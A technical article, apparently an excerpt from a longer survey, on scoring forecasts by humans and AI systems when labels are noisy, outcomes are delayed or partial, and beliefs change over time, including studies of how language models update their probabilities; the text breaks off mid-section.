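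A proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of whatever the evaluator records. If the evaluator records the wrong outcome with probability *e*, a forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* gets the best expected score by reporting *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, which is closer to one-half than *p*. The shift is largest for near-certain beliefs. With a 10% error rate, a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance should report 82%, and one who gives it a 1% chance should report 10.8%.

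Ferro (2017) points out in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that an ordinary proper score can favour the worse forecaster when observations contain errors. If the correct probability is 90%, a report of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.090 against the truth, and a report of 0.82 has 0.096. Against the noisy labels, the expected scores are 0.154 for the report of 0.9 and 0.148 for the report of 0.82, so the worse forecast gets the better (lower) score.

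Ferro adds that scores also change when the quality of the observations changes. If the evaluator cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, the score of the forecaster who reports 0.9 improves from 0.154 to 0.122, even though the forecasts are no better. Someone comparing this year's AI system with last year's could mistake the effect of better record-keeping for an improvement in forecasting.

Measurement error has a similar effect on forecasts of quantities. Suppose a forecaster estimates that 25% of a population has been infected, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and is right to be that uncertain. A survey then measures the share with a standard error of 4 points. The true share should fall between 22% and 28% about 68% of the time, but the survey result will do so only about 45% of the time. The forecaster looks overconfident because the survey is imprecise. *Forecast score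 distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data in which a perfect forecast appears too narrow.

### Adding the errors to the forecast

One fix is for the evaluator to convert the forecaster's reported belief about the truth, 0.9, into a forecast of the label, 0.82, before scoring it. The log loss is then 0.198 if the label is yes and 1.715 if it is no. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, describe the same approach for numerical forecasts, where the evaluator adds the measurement error to the forecast distribution. In the infection example, the evaluator would widen the standard deviation from 3 points to 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²) and score the wider forecast against the survey.

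Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, give a short proof that adding the label's errors to a forecast before scoring it makes honest reporting optimal again. A proper rule gives the best expected score to the correct forecast of the label. When the evaluator adds the errors to an honest belief about the truth, the result is that forecast, so no other report can have a better expected score.

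The funding example already used this approach. Each project's result was in effect a label for whether the research method works, with a 40% error rate, and accounting for those errors turned forecaster A's belief of 0.8 into a forecast of 0.56.

A score that rewards honest forecasts doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, however. Bach and colleagues warn that the ranking may be inaccurate when noise levels differ. Under the Brier score, getting a fraction *e* of the labels wrong multiplies the penalty for a misjudged probability by (1 − 2*e*)². That factor is 0.64 when 10% of labels are wrong and 0.16 when 30% are.

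Suppose half the questions in a test have perfect labels and the other half have noisy labels that are wrong 30% of the time. Forecaster F's probabilities are off by 0.2 on the perfectly labeled questions and exactly right on the noisy ones. Forecaster G's are exactly right on the perfectly labeled questions and off by 0.3 on the noisy ones. Measured against the truth, F is the better forecaster, because F's errors add 0.04 to the Brier score on one half of the questions and G's add 0.09 on the other. If the evaluator instead adjusts the forecasts for the label error rate and scores them against the labels, F's penalty stays at 0.04 but G's falls to 0.014, so G gets the better score.

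### Correcting the score

Ferro's solution is to leave the forecast alone and change the score, so that its average over the label errors equals the score the forecaster would have received against the truth. For yes-or-no questions with an error rate of *e*, the corrected scores are

after a yes label: [(1 − *e*) × *S*(yes) − *e* × *S*(no)] / (1 − 2*e*)

after a no label: [(1 − *e*) × *S*(no) − *e* × *S*(yes)] / (1 − 2*e*)

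Here *S*(yes) and *S*(no) are the ordinary scores for the two outcomes. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a version in which true and false claims have different error rates, and credits the method to Natarajan and colleagues.

A forecast of 0.9 has an ordinary Brier score of 0.01 if the outcome is yes and 0.81 if it is no. If 10% of labels are wrong, the corrected score is (0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.81)/0.8 = −0.09 after a yes label and (0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.01)/0.8 = 0.91 after a no label.

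| Report of 0.9 | Ordinary Brier score | Corrected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Label is yes | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| Label is no | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Average when the truth is yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average when the truth is no | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The averages in the last column are exactly the Brier scores that a report of 0.9 deserves.

A corrected Brier score can be negative, even though a squared difference can't, because negative scores offset the undeserved penalties from wrong labels. When the truth is yes, one label in ten is wrong and gives the forecaster a score of 0.91. The other nine scores have to be slightly negative for the average to equal 0.01, the score against the true outcome. A single corrected score is therefore a poor measure of a single forecast, and only averages over many questions are informative.

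The number of questions an evaluator needs depends heavily on the label error rate. Suppose the truth is yes and the forecaster reports 0.9. If 10% of labels are wrong, the corrected score has a standard deviation of 0.3. If 40% are wrong, the two possible scores are −1.59 and 2.41, and the standard deviation is 1.96. The evaluator would then need about 43 times as many questions to average out the label errors as well as in the 10% case. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

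Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend both repairs to questions with more than two answers. They call adding errors to the forecast "forward" correction and changing the score "backward" correction. They prove that backward correction preserves every forecast's average score, whereas forward correction guarantees only that the best forecast stays the best.

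That favours the corrected score for ranking systems, at least under the Brier score. Log loss is riskier because it has no upper limit, so its corrected version has no lower limit. With 10% of labels wrong, a forecast of 0.9999 gets a corrected log loss of −1.15 when the label is yes, and each additional 9 lowers it further. A system trained on a fixed set of labels could keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident on every question labelled yes. Forward correction avoids this, and *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and more stable in training.

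Bessac and Naveau propose another corrected score, which averages the ordinary scores the report would get if the claim were true and if it were false, weighted by the probability of each given the label. Suppose that 30% of claims are true and 10% of labels are wrong. By Bayes' rule, a claim with a yes label is true with probability 0.79, and a claim with a no label with probability 0.05. A report of 0.9 scores 0.79 × 0.01 + 0.21 × 0.81, or about 0.17, after a yes label, and 0.77 after a no label. These scores are never negative. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) proves that these scores vary no more than Ferro's, and usually vary less.

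The drawback is that the evaluator has to supply a prior probability for the truth, here 30%. Bessac and Naveau's proof treats the forecast as fixed while the truth varies according to that prior, but a good forecaster knows more about each question than the base rate. If the forecaster has good reason to believe a claim is 90% likely, the best report under this score is 0.66, because the evaluator's 30% prior pulls it down. Bessac and Naveau apply the method to wind-speed measurements, which it suits because long records supply a reasonable prior, but for one-off political or scientific questions, the prior itself is what the evaluator wants from the forecaster.

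### What error rate to assume

Forward correction and Ferro's score both need the right error rate, because assuming too many errors rewards overconfidence and assuming too few rewards excessive caution. Suppose an evaluator assumes that 10% of labels are wrong when the real figure is 5%. A forecaster who believes 0.9 does best by reporting 0.95, and anyone whose belief is above about 0.944 does best by claiming certainty. If the real figure is 20%, the forecaster who believes 0.9 does best by reporting 0.80.

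The corrected Brier score can sometimes reveal the first mistake. When the real error rate is 5%, a report of 0.9 on true claims gets an average corrected score of −0.04. A real Brier score can't be negative, so a clearly negative average over many questions suggests that the evaluator has assumed too high an error rate.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting company FutureSearch, measures the error rate for AI-graded questions. Its system of web-browsing AI agents writes forecasting questions from news articles and company reports, then resolves them months later. The system produced 1,499 questions about late 2025. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

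An expert forecaster resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. If every error recorded a yes as a no or a no as a yes, a forecaster who gives a 0.9 probability that the true answer is yes would give a 0.86 probability that the recorded answer is yes, with a range of 0.82 to 0.89 across the interval.

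But only two of the four errors were swapped answers, one in each direction. In the other two, the required data were unavailable, so the system should have annulled the question, but it answered yes or no. The correction formulas assume that every label has a true answer behind it, so they apply only to the swapped answers, which occurred at a rate of about 2%. The evaluator has to find and remove the questions that should have no label.

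Some comparisons between systems are still reliable at a 2% error rate. Wrong labels worsen the scores of confident forecasters more than those of cautious ones, so they can create a gap between two equally accurate systems. If 2% of answers are swapped regardless of the question, that gap averages at most 0.01 in Brier score. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on these questions and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149, so swapped answers alone are unlikely to explain the difference of 0.015. They could explain the 0.006 gap between GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

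The errors probably depend on the question. Bosse and colleagues found that the agents struggled most with databases and with events that the press would not have reported. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list by the end of the year. The Gemini agents got it wrong, because finding no news about an event doesn't show that it didn't happen. On questions like this, a wrong no is more likely than a wrong yes. Applying a single error rate to the whole set will overcorrect some questions and undercorrect others.

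Label errors may also depend on the forecaster. Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and also made the best forecasts. If a model is biased toward predicting that obscure events won't happen, it may give an event a low probability in October and then miss it when resolving the question in January, so the bad forecast would score well. Bosse and colleagues don't report such an effect, but neither correction would remove it, since both assume that label errors are independent of the forecasts. Using different models for forecasting and resolving would reduce the risk.

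Agreement between agents is a poor substitute for checking by hand. Without Opus 4.5, the three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions. Hand-checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours for the sample of 100. Checking four times as many questions would roughly halve the width of the interval but take 87 hours. Patrini and colleagues offer a less laborious method, which is to count how often the labels disagree with the true answer in cases where it is certain. An evaluator could do this by giving the resolver questions with known answers, provided those questions are as hard to look up as the real ones.

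### Figures that change after publication

A first estimate of economic growth is also a noisy observation, but the statistics office later replaces it with a better one. The US figures change partly because tax return data arrives slowly and one of the underlying surveys takes place only every five years.

The evaluator should announce which release counts before anyone forecasts. In the earlier growth example, the revision from 2.1% to 1.8% would reverse the ranking of two forecasters who gave 70% and 30%, so an evaluator who chose the release afterwards could pick the winner. Forecasters who don't know which release counts also have to guess, as they did with the pandemic question about "reported/estimated" cases.

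An early release gives quick feedback, but a later one is usually closer to the truth. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, examined how the choice of figure affects a comparison of US growth forecasts. They compared professional forecasts made one, two and four quarters ahead, expecting the most recent to be best. The data confirmed this, and the evidence was stronger with more precise measures of growth and with later releases. They report no case in which the choice of figure reversed the ranking.

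Hoga and Dimitriadis also show that the scoring formula determines whether measurement errors can distort a ranking. Suppose true growth is 2.0%. The first release is 1.9% with probability 0.8 and 2.4% with probability 0.2, so its errors average zero. One forecaster correctly predicts 2.0%, and another predicts 1.9%.

| Forecast | Average absolute error against the release | Average squared error against the release | Squared error against the truth |
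|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The right forecast wins by 0.01 under squared error, just as it would against the truth, but loses under absolute error. The difference between two forecasts' squared errors is a linear function of the outcome, so errors in the observed outcome cancel out if they average zero. Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which those same errors can still shift.

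The Brier score is a squared error too, but errors in yes-or-no labels don't average zero, because they can only lower a true claim's label or raise a false claim's. The corrected Brier score fixes this by effectively replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 1.125 and −0.125 when 10% of labels are wrong. A true claim's label then averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1.

Asking forecasters for the growth rate itself is often better than asking for the chance that it exceeds 2%. If errors in first releases have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a quarter with true growth of 1.9% has a 42% chance of appearing to exceed 2%, compared with 2% for a quarter with true growth of 1%. No single error rate therefore applies to both quarters. Squared error on the growth rate needs no correction as long as the revisions average zero, but if first releases are usually too low, it will favour forecasters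 who are too pessimistic.

Sometimes evaluators are unsure which dataset to trust. Seasonal weather forecasters often check their predictions against one of several reconstructions of past weather. In *Uncertainties in the observational reference*, Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023) measure the error that comes from picking one arbitrarily. They also show how scores that allow for observation error can approximate a forecast's true skill whichever dataset the evaluator uses.

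### Events that have not happened yet

A forecast of when something will happen can be partly scored long before the question resolves. Suppose one forecaster gave a 40% chance that an event would happen by the end of 2027, and another gave 10%. If 2027 ends without the event, the first forecaster has a log loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats, because they gave that outcome a probability of 0.6. The second forecaster gave it 0.9 and has a log loss of 0.11 nats.

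The evaluator can repeat this every year. Forecasters H and J each spread their probability over possible dates, and the event happens in 2029. Each year's loss uses the probability for that year given that the event has not yet happened. For H in 2028, that probability is 0.15/0.90, or 0.167.

| Year | Result | H's original probability | H's log loss | J's original probability | J's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
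| 2027 | No event | 10% | 0.105 | 40% | 0.511 |
| 2028 | No event | 15% | 0.182 | 30% | 0.693 |
| 2029 | Event | 15% | 1.609 | 20% | 0.405 |
| Total | | | 1.90 | | 1.61 |

By the chain rule, each total is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster originally gave to 2029. The partial scores therefore add up to the final score, whether the evaluator checks every year or every month. Since log loss is never negative, the final loss can't be lower than the loss so far.

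Forecaster H led forecaster J by 0.92 nats after two years but lost in the end, because J had given more probability to the year the event happened. Partial scores favour forecasters who expect the event late or never. A forecaster who said "never" would have had no loss until 2029 and an infinite loss afterwards. Partial scores also can't distinguish between forecasters who gave the same probabilities for the years so far. If one expects an event in the 2050s and another thinks it will almost certainly never happen, both may have given 1% to the years so far, and their scores will be equal.

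The evaluator must also be sure that the event didn't happen. Suppose the public learns of only 80% of such events by the end of the year. The forecaster who said 40% has then in effect given a 32% chance that the event is reported by that date. If no report appears, that forecaster loses 0.39 nats instead of 0.51, and the forecaster who said 10% loses 0.08. This is forward correction again, with errors in only one direction.

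Forecasts of running totals can be scored early in the same way. One question from FutureSearch's system was whether US measles cases in 2025 would reach 2,000. If a forecaster had instead given a probability for each possible total, and the count had passed 1,500 by September, an evaluator could at that point have scored the probability given to totals above 1,500, and scored the rest of the forecast in December.

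### Claims that are partly true

Some questions end with an answer between yes and no. If rain falls on 80% of a city, an evaluator might resolve "it will rain in the city" as 80% true. Log loss extends to such answers through *cross-entropy*, which weights the loss for yes and the loss for no by the resolved fraction *a*:

−*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*)

This is the formula for expected log loss with *a* in place of the forecaster's belief, so reporting *a* gives the lowest loss. If a claim resolves as 80% true, reporting 0.8 gives the lowest loss, 0.50 nats. Reporting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.54, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.69.

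Even the best possible forecast loses 0.50 nats here, whereas a perfect forecast of a clear yes loses nothing. This minimum loss is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect rankings on a shared set of questions. But when systems answer different questions, a system with more partly true claims will look worse. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting each question's minimum loss from its score.

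The formula treats 80% as a fact, and whether that is reasonable depends on where the number comes from. The share of a city that got rain is a measurement, so the usual advice about measurement error applies. For a vague concept, the fraction might be the share of its definitions that hold. If four of five definitions of human-level AGI hold, the claim resolves as 80% true. But that figure depends on which definitions were chosen and on weighting them equally. Adding another version of the one that failed would lower it to 67%. The evaluator should therefore fix the list and the weights in advance. It is better to score the five definitions as separate questions. A forecaster who gives all five the same probability gets the same average log loss as before, and one who can tell the easy definitions from the hard ones scores better.

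The 80% might also be a judge's probability that the claim is true. Cross-entropy then rewards forecasters for predicting what the judge will conclude. The best report still matches the forecaster's own belief if the judge knows everything the forecaster knew and uses it correctly. Bessac and Naveau's score resolves questions this way, counting a yes label as 79% true. Under that score, the best report for a forecaster with a well-founded belief of 0.9 was 0.66, because the judge's probability left out what the forecaster knew.

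Fractional answers also make two different beliefs look the same. A forecaster who is sure that a claim will turn out 80% true should report 0.8, and so should one who sees an 80% chance that it will be entirely true and a 20% chance that it will be entirely false. Cross-entropy gives both forecasters the same score whatever the outcome. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to ask for a probability for each possible fraction and score the probability given to the fraction that the resolver records.

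## Scoring how a long-range forecast changes

Yearly scores can't yet separate a forecaster who expects an event in the 2050s from one who thinks it will almost certainly never happen, even though the two give very different probabilities that it will happen by 2060. Such a probability is a *standing forecast*, one the forecaster keeps updating for a distant or never-observed event. Evaluators can't compare it with the outcome for decades, but they can compare each version with the one before, and some patterns of change are a sign of bad forecasting.

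### Why the changes should average zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an event will happen by 2060, and an important report is due next week. The forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the report will be encouraging, in which case the forecast will rise to 55%. If the report is discouraging, the forecast should fall to 13.3%, because 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.30. If the two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, averaged 35%, the current evidence would already support a forecast of 35%, and the forecaster should give that number now.

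A rational forecaster's successive probabilities for the same event should form a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. This follows from the rules of probability, since today's probability is the average of the probabilities after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is.

The rule is about the average change, so you can still predict which direction is more likely. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the example of a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Suppose the chance of a gaffe is 1% each week and 50 weeks remain. The chance of winning is then 60.5%. A week without a gaffe raises it to 61.1%, and a gaffe cuts it to zero. The forecast has a 99% chance of rising each week, yet its average change is zero. Similarly, the probability that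 something will happen by 2060 should usually fall slightly with each uneventful year, so five small declines in a row are not a sign of irrationality.

The event also has to stay the same from one forecast to the next. "Within the next ten years" covers a different period each time someone asks, so forecasts for it can rise steadily without being inconsistent.

### Betting against a forecast

Vovk turns the martingale property into a betting game. A ticket pays £1 if the event happens, and the forecaster must buy or sell it at a price in pounds equal to the forecast probability. A sceptic who buys a ticket when the forecast is 0.30 and sells it the next day at 0.55 makes 25p. A sceptic who expects the forecast to fall can buy tickets that pay £1 if the event doesn't happen, which cost £1 minus the forecast. The profit comes from the change in price, so the sceptic doesn't have to wait to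 find out whether the event happens.

The sceptic starts with £1 and may never go into debt. If the forecasts form a martingale, every strategy has an expected profit of zero, so the sceptic's expected capital stays at £1. The chance of finishing with £20 or more is then at most 5%, because a higher chance would by itself raise the expected capital above £1. A large profit is therefore evidence against the forecaster.

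One profitable trade is weak evidence that a forecaster is irrational. At a price of 0.30, £1 buys 3.33 tickets, which sell for £1.83 when the forecast reaches 0.55. A sceptic can have up to a 55% chance of ending with that much even if the forecaster is rational. But if the forecast keeps swinging between 0.30 and 0.55, the sceptic can profit repeatedly. Buying at 0.30 and selling at 0.55 multiplies their money by 1.83 on each rise. On each fall, they can buy the opposite tickets at 0.45 and sell them at 0.70, which multiplies it by 1.56. Three rises and three falls turn £1 into about £23. The sceptic has to choose each bet before the forecast moves, because anyone can find a profitable strategy afterwards.

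In the full game, the forecaster gives probabilities for every possible sequence of remaining observations, and the sceptic can buy tickets on any of them. Vovk shows that the sceptic's profit splits into two parts. One comes from an ordinary bet on the next observation, as in the one-step scores described earlier. The other comes from a bet on the gap between the new forecast and the one the old forecast implied.

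Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that if Tuesday is dry, there is a 30% chance of rain on Wednesday. Tuesday is dry, but the new forecast for Wednesday is 55%. Scoring Monday's forecast for Tuesday misses this 25-point change. The change may be reasonable if the forecaster learned something else overnight. But if such changes tend to go in a predictable direction, a sceptic can profit from them.

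### Why no sequence proves a forecaster irrational

The traditional test for irrational beliefs is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person considers fair but that guarantees a loss. Someone who gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, losing 20p either way. The philosopher David Lewis extended the idea to beliefs that change over time. In the version Vovk uses, a forecaster is incoherent over time if a bettor makes money from the sequence of forecasts without ever risking a loss.

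Vovk proves that no sequence of forecasts is incoherent in this sense, as long as the forecaster never gives a probability of zero to something possible. This is because the forecaster may have learned something from outside the game. Before the jump from 30% to 55%, for example, there may have been a 1% chance of news that would justify 55% and a 99% chance of no such news, which would have left the forecast at 29.7%, and these still average to 30%. A sceptic who bought at 30% was risking about a quarter of a penny per ticket, so the profit wasn't guaranteed.

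The proof repeats this step for every change in the sequence. Even a forecast that bounces daily between 5% and 95% could be a rational response to a long run of extremely unlikely news. Changes in a forecast can therefore give only statistical evidence that the forecaster is irrational. An evaluator can say that a rational forecaster would rarely have let a sceptic turn £1 into £23, but not that one never would.

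### Looking several steps ahead

The full game is impractical for long periods. Giving a probability for every possible sequence of wet and dry days over the next 30 days takes more than a billion numbers. Vovk therefore gives a version in which the forecaster covers only the next *K* observations and the sceptic bets only within that window. The window moves forward by one step after each observation. With a seven-day window, each rain forecast takes 127 numbers.

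He uses this version to ask when forecasts are a good guide to action. Suppose someone makes *N* decisions, each time choosing the option with the lowest expected loss according to the current forecast. Each loss is between 0 and 1 and depends on the next *K* observations. Vovk proves that a sceptic has a strategy that will multiply their money by 1/*ε* unless the decision-maker's total loss stays within

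2√(*KN* ln(1/*ε*))

of the loss from any other way of choosing. With 10,000 daily decisions and a sceptic who aims for a 20-fold profit, the margin is 0.035 per decision when each depends only on the next day. It grows to 0.092 for a week ahead and 0.66 for a year ahead. Since no loss can exceed 1, the last of these guarantees very little.

The guarantee weakens because long-range decisions depend on the same outcomes. In Vovk's extreme case, every decision depends on one final observation, which has a 40% chance of being a yes. The best policy is always to act as if it will be a no, but there is a 40% chance that all of these decisions turn out wrong. Likewise, a thousand daily forecasts of one distant event can only be scored against one outcome.

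Each change in a forecast should be zero on average, whatever came before it, so a thousand changes provide many separate chances to catch a mistake even when they all concern the same event.

Vovk also considers questions that never settle. His main game assumes that each observation eventually becomes certain, but no ticket on the infection question from the first section would ever pay out. In an appendix, he discusses *radical probabilism*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that people never learn anything with complete certainty. In this version, the forecaster only announces new probabilities, and the game can go on forever. The sceptic's profit is still the number of tickets multiplied by the change in price.

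Vovk compares the two games to two kinds of investment. A futures contract has a settlement date, but a stock's price can keep changing indefinitely. People still make and lose money on stocks, so a sceptic can still expose predictable changes in a forecast about infections. Vovk leaves open the conditions under which his other results, such as the one about decisions, would also hold.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

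Augenblick and Rabin give sceptics a strategy that requires no knowledge of the subject. It is based on the idea that a forecaster that keeps changing its predictions should be learning something and becoming more certain.

They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. If the forecast is *p*, they define its *uncertainty* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, suppose the forecast changes from *p* to *p*′. The movement minus the reduction is

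(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)]

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

The first factor depends only on information the forecaster has when it states *p*. Given that information, the second factor averages zero because the forecasts form a martingale, so the product also averages zero. This holds for every step, so the sum over any number of steps averages zero too.

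A forecast that goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.4 and 0.6, gives these results:

| Change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The forecaster moved a lot and ended up almost as uncertain as it began.

The excess is also the profit from one of Vovk's betting strategies. The sceptic bets that the forecast will fall when it is above 50% and rise when it is below. At a forecast of 0.7, the sceptic sells 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4, of a ticket. If the forecast then falls to 0.4, the sceptic buys it back for a profit of 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Excess movement therefore shows that the forecast tends to drift back toward 50%, while too little movement shows that it tends to drift away.

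Augenblick and Rabin analyze a forecaster that receives a single piece of evidence. Its forecast moves too much if it overreacts to the evidence or neglects what it knew before, and too little if it underreacts or clings to its earlier view.

### How much movement is too much

Three changes are too few to show that a forecaster is irrational. If a question resolves, its uncertainty falls to zero, so a rational forecast that starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25. The forecaster in the table has a total movement of only 0.17 so far.

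The total movement of individual forecasts also varies widely around the average. Suppose the politician must avoid a gaffe for three more weeks to win and has a 50% chance of a gaffe each week, so the chance of winning is one in eight. The total movement will be 0.016 half the time, 0.078 a quarter of the time and 0.328 a quarter of the time. The average is 0.109, which matches the theoretical value of 1/8 × 7/8.

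Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational forecast starts at 50%, there is at most a 5% chance that its squared changes will add up to more than 2.69. At the pace shown in the table, the forecaster would take 48 changes to reach that total. They also prove that a single forecast can't be judged irrational for moving too little. For example, if a politician's 50% chance of winning depends on avoiding a gaffe for 100 days, half the time the forecast climbs to 100% in tiny steps whose squares add up to about 0.003.

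Combining many questions gives a much sharper test. The evaluator calculates the excess movement for each change, averages the results, and uses a standard significance test to check whether the average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest using this test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Having many changes isn't enough, because thousands of tiny upward steps in forecasts about politicians who never made a gaffe would look like overwhelming evidence of a fault.

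A total of 3 corresponds to about 12 resolved questions that start at 50%, or 34 that start at 10%. Standing forecasts require more questions because they lose only part of their uncertainty during a study. If forecasts start at 50% and typically end near 30% or 70%, each contributes about 0.04, so the evaluator needs about 75. The questions also need to be reasonably independent. If one new AI model raises the forecasts on all 75, the evaluator learns much less than they would from 75 independent questions.

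Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a personal habit. By contrast, after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise, prices for sports events on the betting exchange Betfair moved almost exactly as much as the reduction in uncertainty justified.

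For forecasts of a quantity, such as the share of a population that has been infected, the evaluator also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster is. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of estimates, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster if the possible values are extreme enough. If the forecaster also gives a standard deviation, the expected squared movement of the estimate should equal the expected reduction in variance (the standard deviation squared). Suppose an estimate of 25% has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the forecaster expects new surveys to reduce it to 2. The expected squared movement is 3² − 2² = 5, so the estimate should typically move by about 2.2 points. If estimates like this one usually move by 6 points, the forecaster was overconfident at the start.

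The test misses changes that start from 50%, because the factor 2*p* − 1 is zero there. A forecaster who always starts at 50%, moves to 75% and stays there will pass, even though the change is predictable. Averaging the changes would catch this, which is a good reason to run more than one test.

### Language models that reason their way to more confidence

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models drift toward their existing opinions as they reason. The paper plots each change in belief against the belief that preceded it and uses the slope of the best-fitting line as the score. A rational forecaster's slope should be zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move back toward the middle.

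This is nearly the same test as excess movement. If the changes average zero overall, the average excess movement per step equals −2 times the slope times the variance of the forecasts. So a positive slope means too little movement, and a negative slope means too much.

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The questions came from forecasting platforms, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and acceptance decisions at a machine-learning conference. The models received either no instructions beyond the question, a prompt to think critically, or a prompt to stick to their initial view. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the probability the model seemed to assign at each step.

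When models reasoned step by step on their own, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on the Reddit debates. A slope of 0.037 means that a belief of 90% rises by about 1.5 percentage points more per reasoning step than a belief of 50%. This bias is small but can build up over a long chain of reasoning.

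All three negative slopes came from conference papers when the model was prompted to stick to its initial view, a prompt that should have made entrenchment worse. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative, but none was significantly different from zero. So the bias may depend on how the model reasons.

On forecasting questions, setups with larger scores made less accurate predictions. When a model's step-by-step reasoning had a score of about 0.04, its Brier score tended to be worse than 0.25, the result of always answering 50%. On conference papers, He and colleagues didn't find a convincing link between the score and accuracy, which they attribute to the randomness of acceptance decisions.

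The main doubt is about the measurements. Two people rated small samples of the text, and their ratings had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72 with GPT-4o's estimates, so the estimates probably reflected the text reasonably well. But models may express an opinion more cautiously in the opening lines of an answer than in the conclusion. If so, their beliefs would appear to become more extreme even if they had been equally confident all along. The study also looked only at changes that came from the models' own reasoning, not at how they responded to new evidence.

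### Language models that read the news

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) examined how models respond to evidence. They matched yes-or-no questions on Metaculus with news stories from around the time forecasters were discussing new developments, producing 1,613 pairs. They asked each model for a probability before and after it saw the news, and compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

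The six models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems. The models matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) between 22% and 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but change their forecasts too little.

The design probably makes the models look worse than they were. The models gave probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, while any change in the crowd's forecast, however small, counted as a move. If the crowd went from 60% to 62% and the model answered 6 both times, the model's answer counted as wrong. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

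Giving the models more news didn't help. When the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model received every story since the question opened, its agreement with the crowd fell from 49% to 44% on the direct question and from 34% to 30% on the probabilities. With more news, the larger models more often reported a change when the crowd's forecast hadn't moved. This matters for standing forecasts, which an AI system may have to update dozens of times as old news accumulates.

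Unlike the martingale tests, comparing a model with a crowd can catch a model that ignores important news. But the comparison assumes that the crowd was right to revise its forecast and that the chosen headline caused the revision. The researchers found each headline by searching for articles that resembled a forecaster's comment, so some of the revisions probably had other causes.

### Language models that run experiments, and a correction for noise

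The most recent of these studies, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite problem. It asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction in a long list. In each of ten rounds, the model chose a small batch of experiments and then saw their results, which came from an existing dataset.

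A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read each model's reasoning after each round and estimated the probability that model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 pieces of reasoning.

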